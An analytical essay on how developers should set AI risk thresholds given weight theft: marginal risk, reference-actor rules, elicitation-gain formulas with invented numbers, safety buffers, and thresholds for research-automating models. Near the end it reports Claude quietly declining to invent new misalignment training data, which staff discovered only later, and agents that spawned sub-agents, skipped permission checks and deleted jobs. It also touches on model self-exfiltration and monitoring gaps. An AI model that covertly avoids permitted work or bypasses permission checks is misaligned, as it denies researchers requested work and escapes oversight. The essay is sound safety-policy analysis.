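A comment on *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post attacking the idea of marginal risk, gives a numerical example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. Each of the three could correctly cite that small figure, but if all of them stopped, they would remove the entire 89.28%.

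Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of what one developer could achieve by acting alone, but a poor guide to what the industry as a whole should accept. It can also mislead a developer acting alone. According to Williams and colleagues, even when an equally capable, less protected model exists, weaker protections on a developer's own model can add misuse risk unless attackers already know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The last condition seems especially doubtful for a group that can run several models on its own machines.

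The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk against it, so that small increases can't add up without limit. A related remedy is to compare a model with the tools available in a fixed year. Anthropic used 2023 for its lower weapons threshold, and OpenAI uses 2021. The Frontier Model Forum points out that fixed standards could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors have weaker safeguards. Fixed standards also become less realistic as other tools improve.

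Google uses both kinds of comparison. For its weapons threshold, it measures added harm against a world without generative AI, so the threshold doesn't rise when competitors release better models or protect their models poorly. But Google can choose weaker security than it recommends if competitors' similar models are no better protected.

### Whether defences can catch up

Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so the fifth premise depends on how fast the rest of the world can adapt. Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model that is good at hacking. This is plausible because defenders can use the same model. A software company can use it to find flaws in its own code, and each repair protects every customer who installs it. Developers can also give defenders access first, as Anthropic has done with some of its strongest models.

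Repairs help less against attacks that move quickly or don't rely on unknown flaws. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get past traditional detection faster than defenders can update it. Google's argument is therefore strongest where defenders get a head start and automate their work, and weakest for organisations that take months to install an update.

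Defenders have less time in biology. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic worries that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials. It argues that building a defence would take years at best, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. It doesn't claim that current models have this ability, which it presents as something to test for before release. Society can prepare some defences in advance, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but in Righetti's scenario AI helps people get around that screening.

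Google agrees that some biological defences are hard to build. It still recommends SL2+ for weapons help, the same level it recommends for hacking, because it expects the likely users to be bad at stealing weights. That argument is much weaker if leaks and resale are a serious possibility, but its argument about hacking remains about as strong.

### What caution would cost

A developer that accepted all five premises for every harm might have no acceptable way to keep a dangerous model. RAND judged in 2024 that security against the most capable states was not yet possible, so the developer would have to stop training before the model became dangerous. It would give up the model's uses in medicine and computer security, as well as its help with alignment research, which Carlsmith thinks could be most valuable at about this level of capability.

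Withholding a finished model from customers does little by itself to prevent theft, because the weights are still on the developer's servers. It helps if the developer, with no customers to serve, then keeps fewer copies, on machines cut off from the internet. Such a model could still work for a small group of safety researchers, though they would have less computing power and fewer colleagues. Developers who fear theft therefore have reason to change where a dangerous model runs before they give up the research it could do.

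Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering supervised alternatives, demand will shift to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules. In a survey Gomes cites, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey suggests that ordinary users work around bans, but it is weak evidence about would-be weapons makers, who are few and may find substitutes harder to obtain.

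Countries without their own AI infrastructure would bear much of the burden. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offer the processors that AI needs. People elsewhere depend heavily on models they can download and adapt. Casper and colleagues say that keeping some models' weights closed could hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power. A threshold set too low therefore has drawbacks even if it never stops a leading company from training anything, because it could discourage the release of smaller models that would have done little harm.

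Developers can mostly recover these costs by releasing the model later, but they can't retrieve a stolen model. This difference favours caution when the delay is short and the possible harm is an epidemic. It is a weaker argument for an open-ended halt, because less careful developers may build an equally dangerous model in the meantime and protect it badly.

### Four rules for choosing a reference actor

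Developers could respond to these uncertainties by always assuming a thief, or by assuming only the strongest attacker their security doesn't stop. They could instead match the actor to each kind of harm, or weight every actor by probability.

Suppose a developer protects its weights at SL3 and has good filters for customers. Without safeguards, its model could guide a science graduate through making a known virus and find unknown flaws in software. The rules treat a lone would-be bioweapon maker and a state intelligence service as follows.

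| Rule | Lone would-be bioweapon maker | State intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume a thief | Has an unguarded copy | Has an unguarded copy |
| Assume the strongest attacker that security doesn't stop | Can't steal the weights, so counts only as a customer facing filters | Has an unguarded copy |
| Match the actor to each kind of harm | Sets the threshold for known viruses, with access still to be decided | Sets the threshold for the most serious hacking, with access still to be decided |
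| Weight actors by probability | Counts in proportion to a small chance of getting a copy and a large gain from it | Counts in proportion to a larger chance of theft, with little gain for known viruses and more for hacking |

Always assuming a thief is the simplest rule, and it needs no forecast. It also covers routes that nobody anticipated, such as the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months. The assumption is nearly accurate for an intelligence service at SL3, which isn't meant to stop such services, but it treats a lone attacker's small chance of access as a certainty. The developer also gets no credit for security, because the threshold would be the same at SL1 as at SL4. A company could spend heavily on protecting its weights and still not be allowed to train anything more capable.

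A developer can fix that problem by assuming the strongest attacker its security doesn't stop, since better security then rules out more thieves. But the most capable thief may not be the most dangerous user. The intelligence service can call on its country's virologists and would gain little from help with a known virus. A developer that tested only what the service would gain could conclude that the model's biological help hardly mattered. The rule counts the graduate, who would gain a great deal, only as a customer, even if the service later loses control of its copy.

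Companies come closest to matching the actor to the harm. Anthropic's 2026 policy lists different people for each threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's thresholds depend on both the user's expertise and the novelty of the weapon. Microsoft rates a model "High" if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education making a known weapon, or to an expert making a new one. This approach measures how much the model helps the right person, but it doesn't settle how that person would get past the safeguards. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether it assumes a lone attacker has an ordinary account or a leaked copy.

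Weighting by probability is the soundest approach in principle, because the other rules leave out or round off the chance of access. For the lone attacker, a developer could start from Righetti's estimate that unguarded AI help would cause about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. A 2% chance that the model became available to everyone would then account for 240 expected deaths a year. For the intelligence service, the developer would have to estimate how much a theft would add to the access the service may already have. The Russian group automated much of its espionage with a customer's access to Claude, so stealing the weights would mainly give it a stronger model without filters or the risk of a ban.

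Nobody can check the 2% figure. A developer that wants to release a model could use 0.2% instead, and outsiders would have little evidence to prove it wrong. The estimate of harm is also very uncertain, so the product of the two could easily be off by a factor of a hundred. A precise calculation would overstate how much the developer knows.

Combining rules would work better than using any single one. The developer should first match the actor to the harm and measure the gain of the people who would benefit most. It should then list every way those people could get a copy of the model without safeguards, including from a stronger thief, and publish a probability range for each. If the developer's security isn't designed to stop a thief who would use the model directly, the developer should assume that the thief has the model unless it can give specific evidence otherwise.

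At SL3, the developer should therefore assume that the intelligence service has a copy when setting the threshold for hacking, then decide how much of the harm defenders could prevent. For the lone attacker, the developer should look mainly at thieves who would publish or sell the weights, such as hacktivists, criminals and angry employees. SL3 is meant to stop most of them, so a developer that actually meets it can treat an amateur with a stolen copy as unlikely. A developer whose security standard excludes its best-placed insiders, as Anthropic's does, has less reason to assume this, because one of them could put the model online.

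## How far the assumption lowers the threshold

A developer that has chosen its reference actors still has to decide how high a test score it can accept. The answer depends on two quantities. D is the capability at which harm becomes catastrophic in a particular actor's hands. The elicitation gain, g, is the difference between what that actor gets from the model and what the developer measured in a helpful-only test. An actor who gets a model with a helpful-only score of T can use a capability of T + g. To keep this from exceeding D, the developer can accept a score of at most

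T = D − g

The developer repeats the calculation for every actor with access and uses the lowest result.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. It measures capability in months of AI progress after an arbitrary starting date. Suppose D is 24, the level leading models would reach two years after that date.

| Actor | Elicitation gain (g) | Highest acceptable helpful-only score |
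|---|---|---|
| Customer held back by safeguards | −6 | 30 |
| Thief who only removes refusals | 0 | 24 |
| Thief who also adds skill | +4 | 20 |

How much time a developer loses by assuming a skilled thief depends on when it would otherwise have stopped. A developer that relied on its safeguards and planned to stop at month 30 loses ten months, the full gap between the highest and lowest ceilings. One that already tests helpful-only models and stops when they reach D would have stopped at month 24, so it loses only four.

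A company might use both ceilings, requiring extra protections once a helpful-only model scores 24 and relying on good filters to justify releasing models that score up to 30. If it has to plan for a skilled thief, it needs the extra protections at 20, four months earlier, and filters can't justify releasing models that score higher than that. Until it can keep the thief out, it reaches its release limit ten months earlier.

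### Counting lost safeguards twice

A helpful-only test already measures a model without its refusals, so lowering the ceiling because a thief could remove them counts their loss twice. Suppose a model scores 18 months on the helpful-only test and a skilled thief could raise that to 22, still below the danger threshold of 24. If the developer added another six months for lost safeguards, it would estimate the stolen version at 28 and halt a model it could have kept. Its ceiling for the helpful-only score would have fallen from 20 to 14.

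A ceiling of 14 would be correct if evaluators had tested the finished product with its safeguards on. That product would score 12, and the thief would gain ten months over it, six by escaping the safeguards and four by adding skill. The opposite mistake, applying the ceiling of 20 to tests of the finished product, is more dangerous because a developer could then accept a model that scored 26 without safeguards and 30 in the thief's hands. A published threshold therefore means little unless the developer also says which version it tests.

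Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, avoided the first mistake. Anthropic reasoned that an attacker who stole a model could almost certainly fine-tune away its refusal training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. Refusals were therefore probably irrelevant to whether the model had crossed the threshold, which was meant to describe its "underlying knowledge and abilities". Safeguards counted only later, when experts attacked the finished product.

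Anthropic also counted some of the skill a thief could add. Under its 2023 policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could do the dangerous task immediately or after elicitation, including fine-tuning, that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $300 million to train, the limit would be $3 million, which is within the range OpenAI later assumed an attacker would spend on fine-tuning gpt-oss. If Anthropic's testers had made improvements on that scale, lowering the threshold further to account for the thief's skill would have been another double count.

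Google took a similar approach in the first version of its framework, published in May 2024. It counted capabilities as the model's own even when they came from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning or from software built around the model.

Developers can also count theft twice if they keep the ceiling at 20 because of a skilled thief whom their security already rules out. The Frontier Model Forum helps prevent this by separating enabling thresholds from a second set that developers apply once safeguards are in place. The thief always counts towards the enabling thresholds, but counts towards the second set only if the company's security might fail to stop them.

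### Adding the chance of theft

"Might fail" covers a wide range of probabilities, and the formula so far treats every actor who could get the model as if they had it. Suppose instead that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights each year, and that a theft has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. The yearly risk is then

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

If the developer accepts a risk of at most 0.1% a year, it has to bring the chance of theft below 1%. These figures are also invented. The Frontier Model Forum notes that real estimates of AI risk often come from consulting experts.

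A limit of 0.1% would be lax by the standards of other industries. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which compares Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance, cites a non-exhaustive survey of limits on events that kill at least 1,000 people. Across several countries and industries, the highest tolerable frequency ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. Even the loosest limit, 0.01%, is ten times stricter than 0.1%. In the example, that limit would require a yearly chance of theft below 0.1%.

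Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend an absolute limit of this kind, measured above the risk that would exist without AI. In 2023 Anthropic tentatively considered setting a higher threshold where AI became the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. That threshold depends on the size of the other risks. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite research suggesting a baseline of about 1% a year for a biological catastrophe, but estimates vary and a company could choose one that suited it. At that baseline, a developer with a 0.5% yearly risk from theft would increase the total by half. Five developers, each with the same independent risk, would together add about 2.5% a year.

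They would apply their limits to a model's risk before any protections, to decide when it needs stronger ones. The 0.1% limit in the example applies to the risk that remains after protections, so better security can make a more capable model acceptable.

Suppose the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe depends on the capability of the thief's version. The chance is 10% at a capability of 24, doubles with every three months of progress above that, and halves with every three months below it. The thief still adds four months of capability.

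| Yearly chance of theft | Highest acceptable chance that a theft leads to catastrophe | Thief's capability at that point | Highest acceptable helpful-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 17 | 13 |
| 1% | 10% | 24 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 27 | 23 |
| 0.25% | 40% | 30 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 34 | 30 |

Cutting the chance of theft from 5% to 1% raises the ceiling by seven months, and each halving after that raises it by another three. At 0.1%, the highest score allowed is the same for the thief as for the customer held back by safeguards, so tighter security would no longer raise the overall ceiling. Customers would also account for some of the permitted risk, so a real developer would need somewhat better security than the table suggests.

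The first row sets a stricter ceiling than the simple formula did, even though the formula treated theft as certain. This is because choosing D also means deciding how much risk to accept. With D at 24, the simple formula allows a stolen model to have up to a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, which would be a hundred times the 0.1% limit if theft were certain. Treating theft as certain is therefore cautious only if D is low enough. A developer that sets D where catastrophe becomes likely, instead of where it first becomes a serious possibility, could assume a thief and still accept too much risk.

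How much security helps depends on how quickly danger grows with capability. If the chance of catastrophe doubled every month instead of every three, cutting the chance of theft from 5% to 1% would raise the ceiling by about two months. If it doubled every six months, the same cut would raise it by about 14 months. Nobody has measured this rate. A developer would also have to estimate the chance of theft, since RAND's security levels don't give a yearly probability of it.

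### Gains, users and scales that vary

A single value of g is unlikely to fit every kind of harm, since fine-tuning improved an open model's chemistry much more than it improved gpt-oss's hacking. If D were 24 for both, and a thief could add one month of skill in hacking and six in chemistry, the ceilings would be 23 for hacking and 18 for chemistry. A general allowance of four months would set both ceilings at 20, which is too strict for hacking and too lenient for chemistry.

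The gain can also grow after a theft. If it starts at four months and the thief's methods add half a month of capability every month, it reaches seven after six months and ten after a year. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, only the growth until then matters, and the ceiling in the example falls from 20 to 17.

In 2023, Anthropic described an extreme version of this problem. It thought there was a small risk that later improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques could enable a stolen model to survive and spread on its own, because the size of those improvements was hard to estimate. In 2025, Anthropic still measured progress in these techniques in months because it had no better way to measure their effect. It ran a full set of tests after six months' worth of such progress, although six months could bring a breakthrough or almost no improvement.

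D also differs between actors. Anthropic left state programmes that specifically targeted the company out of its 2025 security standard, partly because it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In the formula, these programmes had a much higher D than an amateur.

Suppose that, for making a known virus, D is 24 for a science graduate and 36 for a state laboratory with its own virologists. If the state steals the model and adds four months of skill, its ceiling is 32. The graduate's ceiling as an ordinary customer is 30, so the graduate sets the overall ceiling even though the state is far more capable. If the state loses control of its improved copy, the graduate also benefits from the four months of added skill, and the overall ceiling drops to 20. A developer that calculated a separate ceiling for each actor could miss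 this combination.

Better defences can raise D. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to reduce the protections on a model if defences against biological or cyber threats improved, or if the dangerous information became more widely available from other sources. Anthropic ruled out counting other companies' language models as such sources, to avoid a race to the bottom. A ceiling of 20 this year might therefore reasonably become 22 later, with no change in the model or its security.

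The formula's most serious weakness is that capability has no single scale. The closest measure developers have is effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A fourfold increase in effective compute means that performance has improved as much as it would have with four times the computing power and the old methods. In 2025, Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of data from relevant subjects such as programming and science, but called this an open research question. A different weighting could produce a different figure for the same model.

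An average also hides uneven skills. A model could be at 24 in programming and 15 in laboratory work, and fine-tuning could widen the gap by improving only one of them. A month of progress isn't a fixed amount either, because developers may advance much further in four months when AI does some of the research.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by applying the formula to one dangerous task at a time, using scores from tests of that task. Anderson-Samways and colleagues similarly recommend separate risk limits for biological and cyber misuse. Months of progress are a poor unit for setting a ceiling, though they are still useful for explaining what would be lost by lowering it.

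### Safety buffers in published policies

Developers have previously set numerical margins, called safety buffers, below their danger thresholds, mainly because their models keep improving between tests. They design the tests to raise an alarm while a model is still some distance below the threshold, so that it doesn't cross the threshold unnoticed during training.

| Policy | When the company planned to test | Buffer below the threshold |
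|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Google, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google, February 2025 | Regularly | A buffer with no figure |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation | Room for theft or modification, with no figure |

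Other companies used similar numbers. According to METR, the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

A rough conversion into months suggests that the sixfold buffer was large. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic explains what it means by doubling the rate of progress with an example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. At that pace, a sixfold increase takes about ten months, compared with the four months added by the skilled thief in the earlier example.

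But the developer's own progress could use up most of the buffer. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a model could be just below the alarm at one test and grow fourfold before the next. It would then be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold, or about two months of growth at the same pace. Google's buffer was the same size as its testing interval, so in the worst case none of it would remain. A thief who took either model just before the next test and added four months of skill would have a model above the threshold, unless the developer had already accounted for the thief's skill when measuring the model.

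Both companies' definitions included fine-tuning, so in principle the buffer didn't have to cover it. But Anthropic also expected its buffer to help if a model already in use turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, and thought it would not have to withdraw the model in most such cases. The buffer was therefore meant to cover both growth in capability between tests and errors in the tests, so a developer can't count on having all of it for either.

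In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal at that stage because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

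This is a strong reason to doubt any precise value of g. Anthropic had the model, the training data and its own records of earlier models, and still could not say with confidence how far the model was from the threshold. It would know much less about an unidentified thief's data and methods. If the gain in the worked example could be anywhere from zero to eight months, the ceiling could be anywhere from 16 to 24.

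Google removed the figures from its framework in February 2025 but kept the idea of a buffer. Under the 2026 version, Google can test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. It can also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a more concrete safeguard for close cases. If a model was barely below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place.

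Using a flexible buffer is probably more honest than stating a sixfold figure that the developer can't verify. But outsiders can't tell whether a company using one has left enough room for a thief, or any room at all. A company could address this by publishing a range for g on each dangerous task, along with the actor that sets the ceiling and the version of the model it tested.

A range would also help a company decide when to act. In the example, the company could start strengthening its security when a helpful-only model scored 16, the lowest plausible ceiling, and halt training if a model reached 20 before the security was ready. It would still accept some risk between those scores, because a thief might add more than four months of skill. But security work takes a long time, and starting it too early is a much smaller mistake than halting training too early.

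## Thresholds for models that can do AI research

Someone who steals a model that can do AI research can use it to build a stronger one, and then use that to build another. A fixed margin of a few months allows only for slight improvements to the stolen model. The eventual danger may exceed anything the developer could have measured, because the most dangerous model doesn't exist yet when the theft happens.

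The case for assuming a thief is also stronger for AI research than for weapons. Most people who would gain from help with a virus couldn't steal a model, but the governments best able to steal one are also likely to have the chips and engineers to use it for research. A state that only meant to catch up with a rival could still lose control of what it built, or gain enough power to threaten everyone else. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gives the example of an authoritarian regime whose lead in AI reinforces itself until it becomes a major advantage in war and surveillance.

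### From the stolen model to its successors

A rough formula shows why a fixed margin fails. Let c be the stolen model's capability, in months of progress at a leading developer's usual pace. Let r be the thief's own pace as a fraction of that, and s the factor by which the model speeds the thief up. After t months, the thief has a model of capability

C = c + r · s · t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stolen model is at 18 and catastrophe becomes possible at 24. A state that normally works at half the leading pace doubles its speed with the stolen model, so r · s is 1 and it reaches 24 in six months. Starting from its own model, at 12, without that help, it would have needed two years. The state's gain over the stolen model is 12 months of progress after one year and 24 after two, and it grows faster if each new model raises s.

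At their usual pace, leading developers would also get from 18 to 24 in six months, so the thief would not get there before them. The theft would mainly add a second owner who might use no safeguards. It would do more harm if the leading developers had stopped at 18 to make their systems safe, because the thief would then overtake them.

Anthropic worries about much larger speed-ups. In its most acute scenario, AI research speeds itself up and effective compute grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in one year. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration elsewhere, that would take roughly three to ten years. Nobody has observed anything like this, and the range is too wide to set a threshold with. But the scenario explains why Anthropic treats even a doubling of the pace as an early warning.

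### Google's argument that outsiders won't do better

Google usually assumes that outsiders may try much harder than its own evaluators to draw out a model's abilities, but it makes an exception for AI research. As a leading AI company, it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into that field than it does. It may therefore judge how close a model is to the threshold partly from how much its own research has sped up, as well as from tests.

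The argument is good but limited. Google's AI researchers have every reason to get the most out of each model, and they learn from daily use how much it helps them. Google has no weapons programme that could provide similar evidence about weapons work. Refusals hardly affect the result for AI research, since most of the work is ordinary programming and mathematics.

If Google is right, the thief's elicitation gain is close to zero at the time of the theft, and the theft mainly removes oversight. Google warns that a stolen model is more likely to run without adequate control. A thief could let thousands of copies work unsupervised and train a successor that nobody had tested.

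A state with a large programme is the hardest case for the claim. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 30% of them for research and the rest to serve customers. A state that pooled 600,000 chips from its laboratories and companies, and had no customers to serve, could put twice as much computing power into research. It might still have fewer good researchers, but "effort" covers both computing power and researchers. Google's expectation is also based on what other groups do now, not on what a government might do once it had a model worth the expense.

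Skipping oversight can also make research faster. If reviews, approvals and safety tests take up a fifth of a company's research time, a thief who drops them works 25% faster with the same model. A company judging by its own experience would then underestimate what the thief could achieve.

Experience with a model also takes time to build up. Google's lower research threshold applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so nobody can tell from use alone whether a model that finished training last week has reached it, and a thief could take the model before there was any record of its use. METR has run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) it doubts that people accurately judge such effects on their own work. It especially doubts that staff can estimate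 the most anyone could get from a model they have barely used. METR recommends also tracking measurable quantities, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on research.

Google's claim is therefore reasonable for most companies and for any criminal group, but it could be wrong for a national programme. That error may still matter less than it would for weapons. In the earlier example, working 25% faster would bring the state to 24 in just under five months instead of six. The thief could gain far more from building successors than from getting extra skill out of the original model.

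### What a thief needs besides the weights

A stolen research model is useful to a thief only as part of a research programme. The thief has to supply more of that programme if the model assists researchers than if it replaces them.

| Requirement | Model that speeds up researchers | Model that can replace researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Enough to run the model, try out ideas and train successors | More, because copies of the model also do the researchers' work |
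| Staff | People who can choose good experiments and judge the results | Engineers to keep the machines running, and someone to set goals |
| Data | Training data and records of past experiments | The model could collect or generate much of it |
| Surrounding software | Tools that fit the model into research work | The model could rebuild much of it |

The last three requirements shrink as models improve. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. A thief with a model like that would have a good start on rebuilding the software around it. The thief would find it harder to learn which experiments had already failed, knowledge that can save a laboratory months.

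A better model reduces a thief's other requirements more than it reduces the need for computing power. In Anthropic's illustration, more computing power and better training methods each contribute a factor of three to the ninefold yearly growth. Doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. A thief who couldn't add any chips would have to get all of that growth from better methods, which would normally take four years. Finding better methods also requires chips to run experiments.

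A crime syndicate that stole the weights would therefore get a model that programs well, but probably couldn't use it to build much stronger models. The syndicate could rent chips, but training a leading model takes a great many of them for a long time, and their owner might notice. The main reference actors are states with large data centres and companies that such states support. A syndicate still matters because it could sell them the model.

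Under Google's wording, the thief could also be an AI system. Google's security measures are meant to keep people from stealing a model and to keep the model from copying itself out. An escaped model would face the same shortage of chips as a human thief.

### Why the recommended security rises

The shrinking list of requirements helps explain why Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and SL4 for one that can fully automate a research team. Google thinks the theft of a model at the lower threshold could have lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI. But the weights would be less useful without the workflows that produce much of the acceleration, so Google doesn't think protecting the weights justifies security that would substantially slow its own work.

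If a stolen model could fully automate AI research, the thief might need little more than computing power. Google thinks the result could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against rapidly improving AI systems in hostile hands, and it accepts substantial harm to innovation at this level.

The wide gap between the two thresholds is the weak point. METR describes a case in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people only choose the direction. In that case, progress could speed up massively without full automation. Google might still recommend only SL3 for such a model because it couldn't do a whole team's work, but a state that stole the model and had a few capable research directors would have nearly everything it needed.

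Anthropic has a single threshold that a model can reach in two ways. Either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

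Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 in both cases, so it asks for stronger security than Google does against a thief who could use the model to speed up AI research but not fully automate it. Its reason is that faster AI research could very quickly lead to all the other dangers, including new weapons.

Even SL4 may not keep out a leading state that makes the theft a top priority. Anthropic's requirement applies to attackers outside a credible safety regime, so SL4 might be enough if the leading states joined one. If a state stayed out and wanted the model badly, the developer would need something closer to SL5. Google concedes that RAND didn't design its scale for this kind of risk, but uses it because nothing better is available.

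### How close models came in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "far from" fully automating research, and rated the risk very low. METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Most of Anthropic's own tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, they could still have thought the chance was substantial. Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR based its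 own conclusion partly on its tests and partly on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation, when a large speed-up could be dangerous too. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's reason for the lower confidence, which is that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

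Scores on CoBench, a newer test, still had room to rise. In it, a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
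| Model 2 (unreleased) | 62.8% |

The remaining 22 points are hard to convert into time. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so scores don't rise steadily, and diagnosing a known problem is only part of research. Still, the test revealed a difference that barely showed up on Anthropic's index of overall capability, where Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead. Mowshowitz puts that lead at about a month of progress but suspects it understates the model, perhaps because Anthropic built it for internal work rather than general use. A developer that based its research threshold on a general index could therefore be late to notice a model that was unusually good at research.

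In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027".

### Alignment research on an internal model

The obvious way to use a research-capable model for alignment is to keep it inside the company. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, though not necessarily for that reason. Its staff use the model heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so it hasn't presented this one as too dangerous for customers.

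Keeping a model internal removes the risk from customers, but the risks from thieves, insiders and the model's own behaviour remain. The highest acceptable capability is the lowest of the remaining actors' ceilings, so better refusals and customer filters no longer do much to raise it, but better security does. In the earlier example, cutting the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.25% raised the thief's ceiling by six months.

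Refusals can even hinder alignment research. In a controlled experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, which staff discovered three days later while reading its notebook. Alignment researchers often need to build misaligned models to study them, so they have good reason to want a version that refuses less. That version would also be more useful to a malicious employee.

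Insiders therefore need their own controls. Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds, but not for models that only help with weapons or hacking. Anthropic's monitoring has gaps. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An insider using agents to do something less disruptive might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters.

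Stronger security also slows research. Suppose a model that a company can safely run on its ordinary network makes alignment researchers 1.5 times as fast, and a stronger model that it can run only on isolated machines would make them twice as fast if isolation didn't slow them down. The stronger model is worth using only if isolation reduces their output by less than a quarter. Anthropic has been trying to find out how large that loss is. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure the lost productivity, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had not put comparable work into physical security.

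Theft would also limit how long a developer could stay in Carlsmith's useful range, where capable but controllable systems could work on alignment. If a state has a stolen copy and needs six months to build something dangerous, leading developers who slow down for two years have only six months before someone else passes the upper end of the range, and they might not know they have a deadline.

Security alone can't determine the upper limit of the useful range. Mowshowitz objects that security addresses theft and perhaps internal misuse, but not a company gaining too much power or losing control of its own systems. He is right that a perfectly guarded model could still be too dangerous to run. But alignment researchers can use a model in the useful range to study those problems, and they will have less time to do so if someone steals the model.

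Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 1, 2027, several months after it thinks automated research could arrive. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that at this threshold the company commits only to pursuing its roadmap goals, which are not hard commitments. If a model that can automate research came first, Anthropic could limit it to a small alignment team on isolated machines until the improvements were in place, but its policy doesn't require this.
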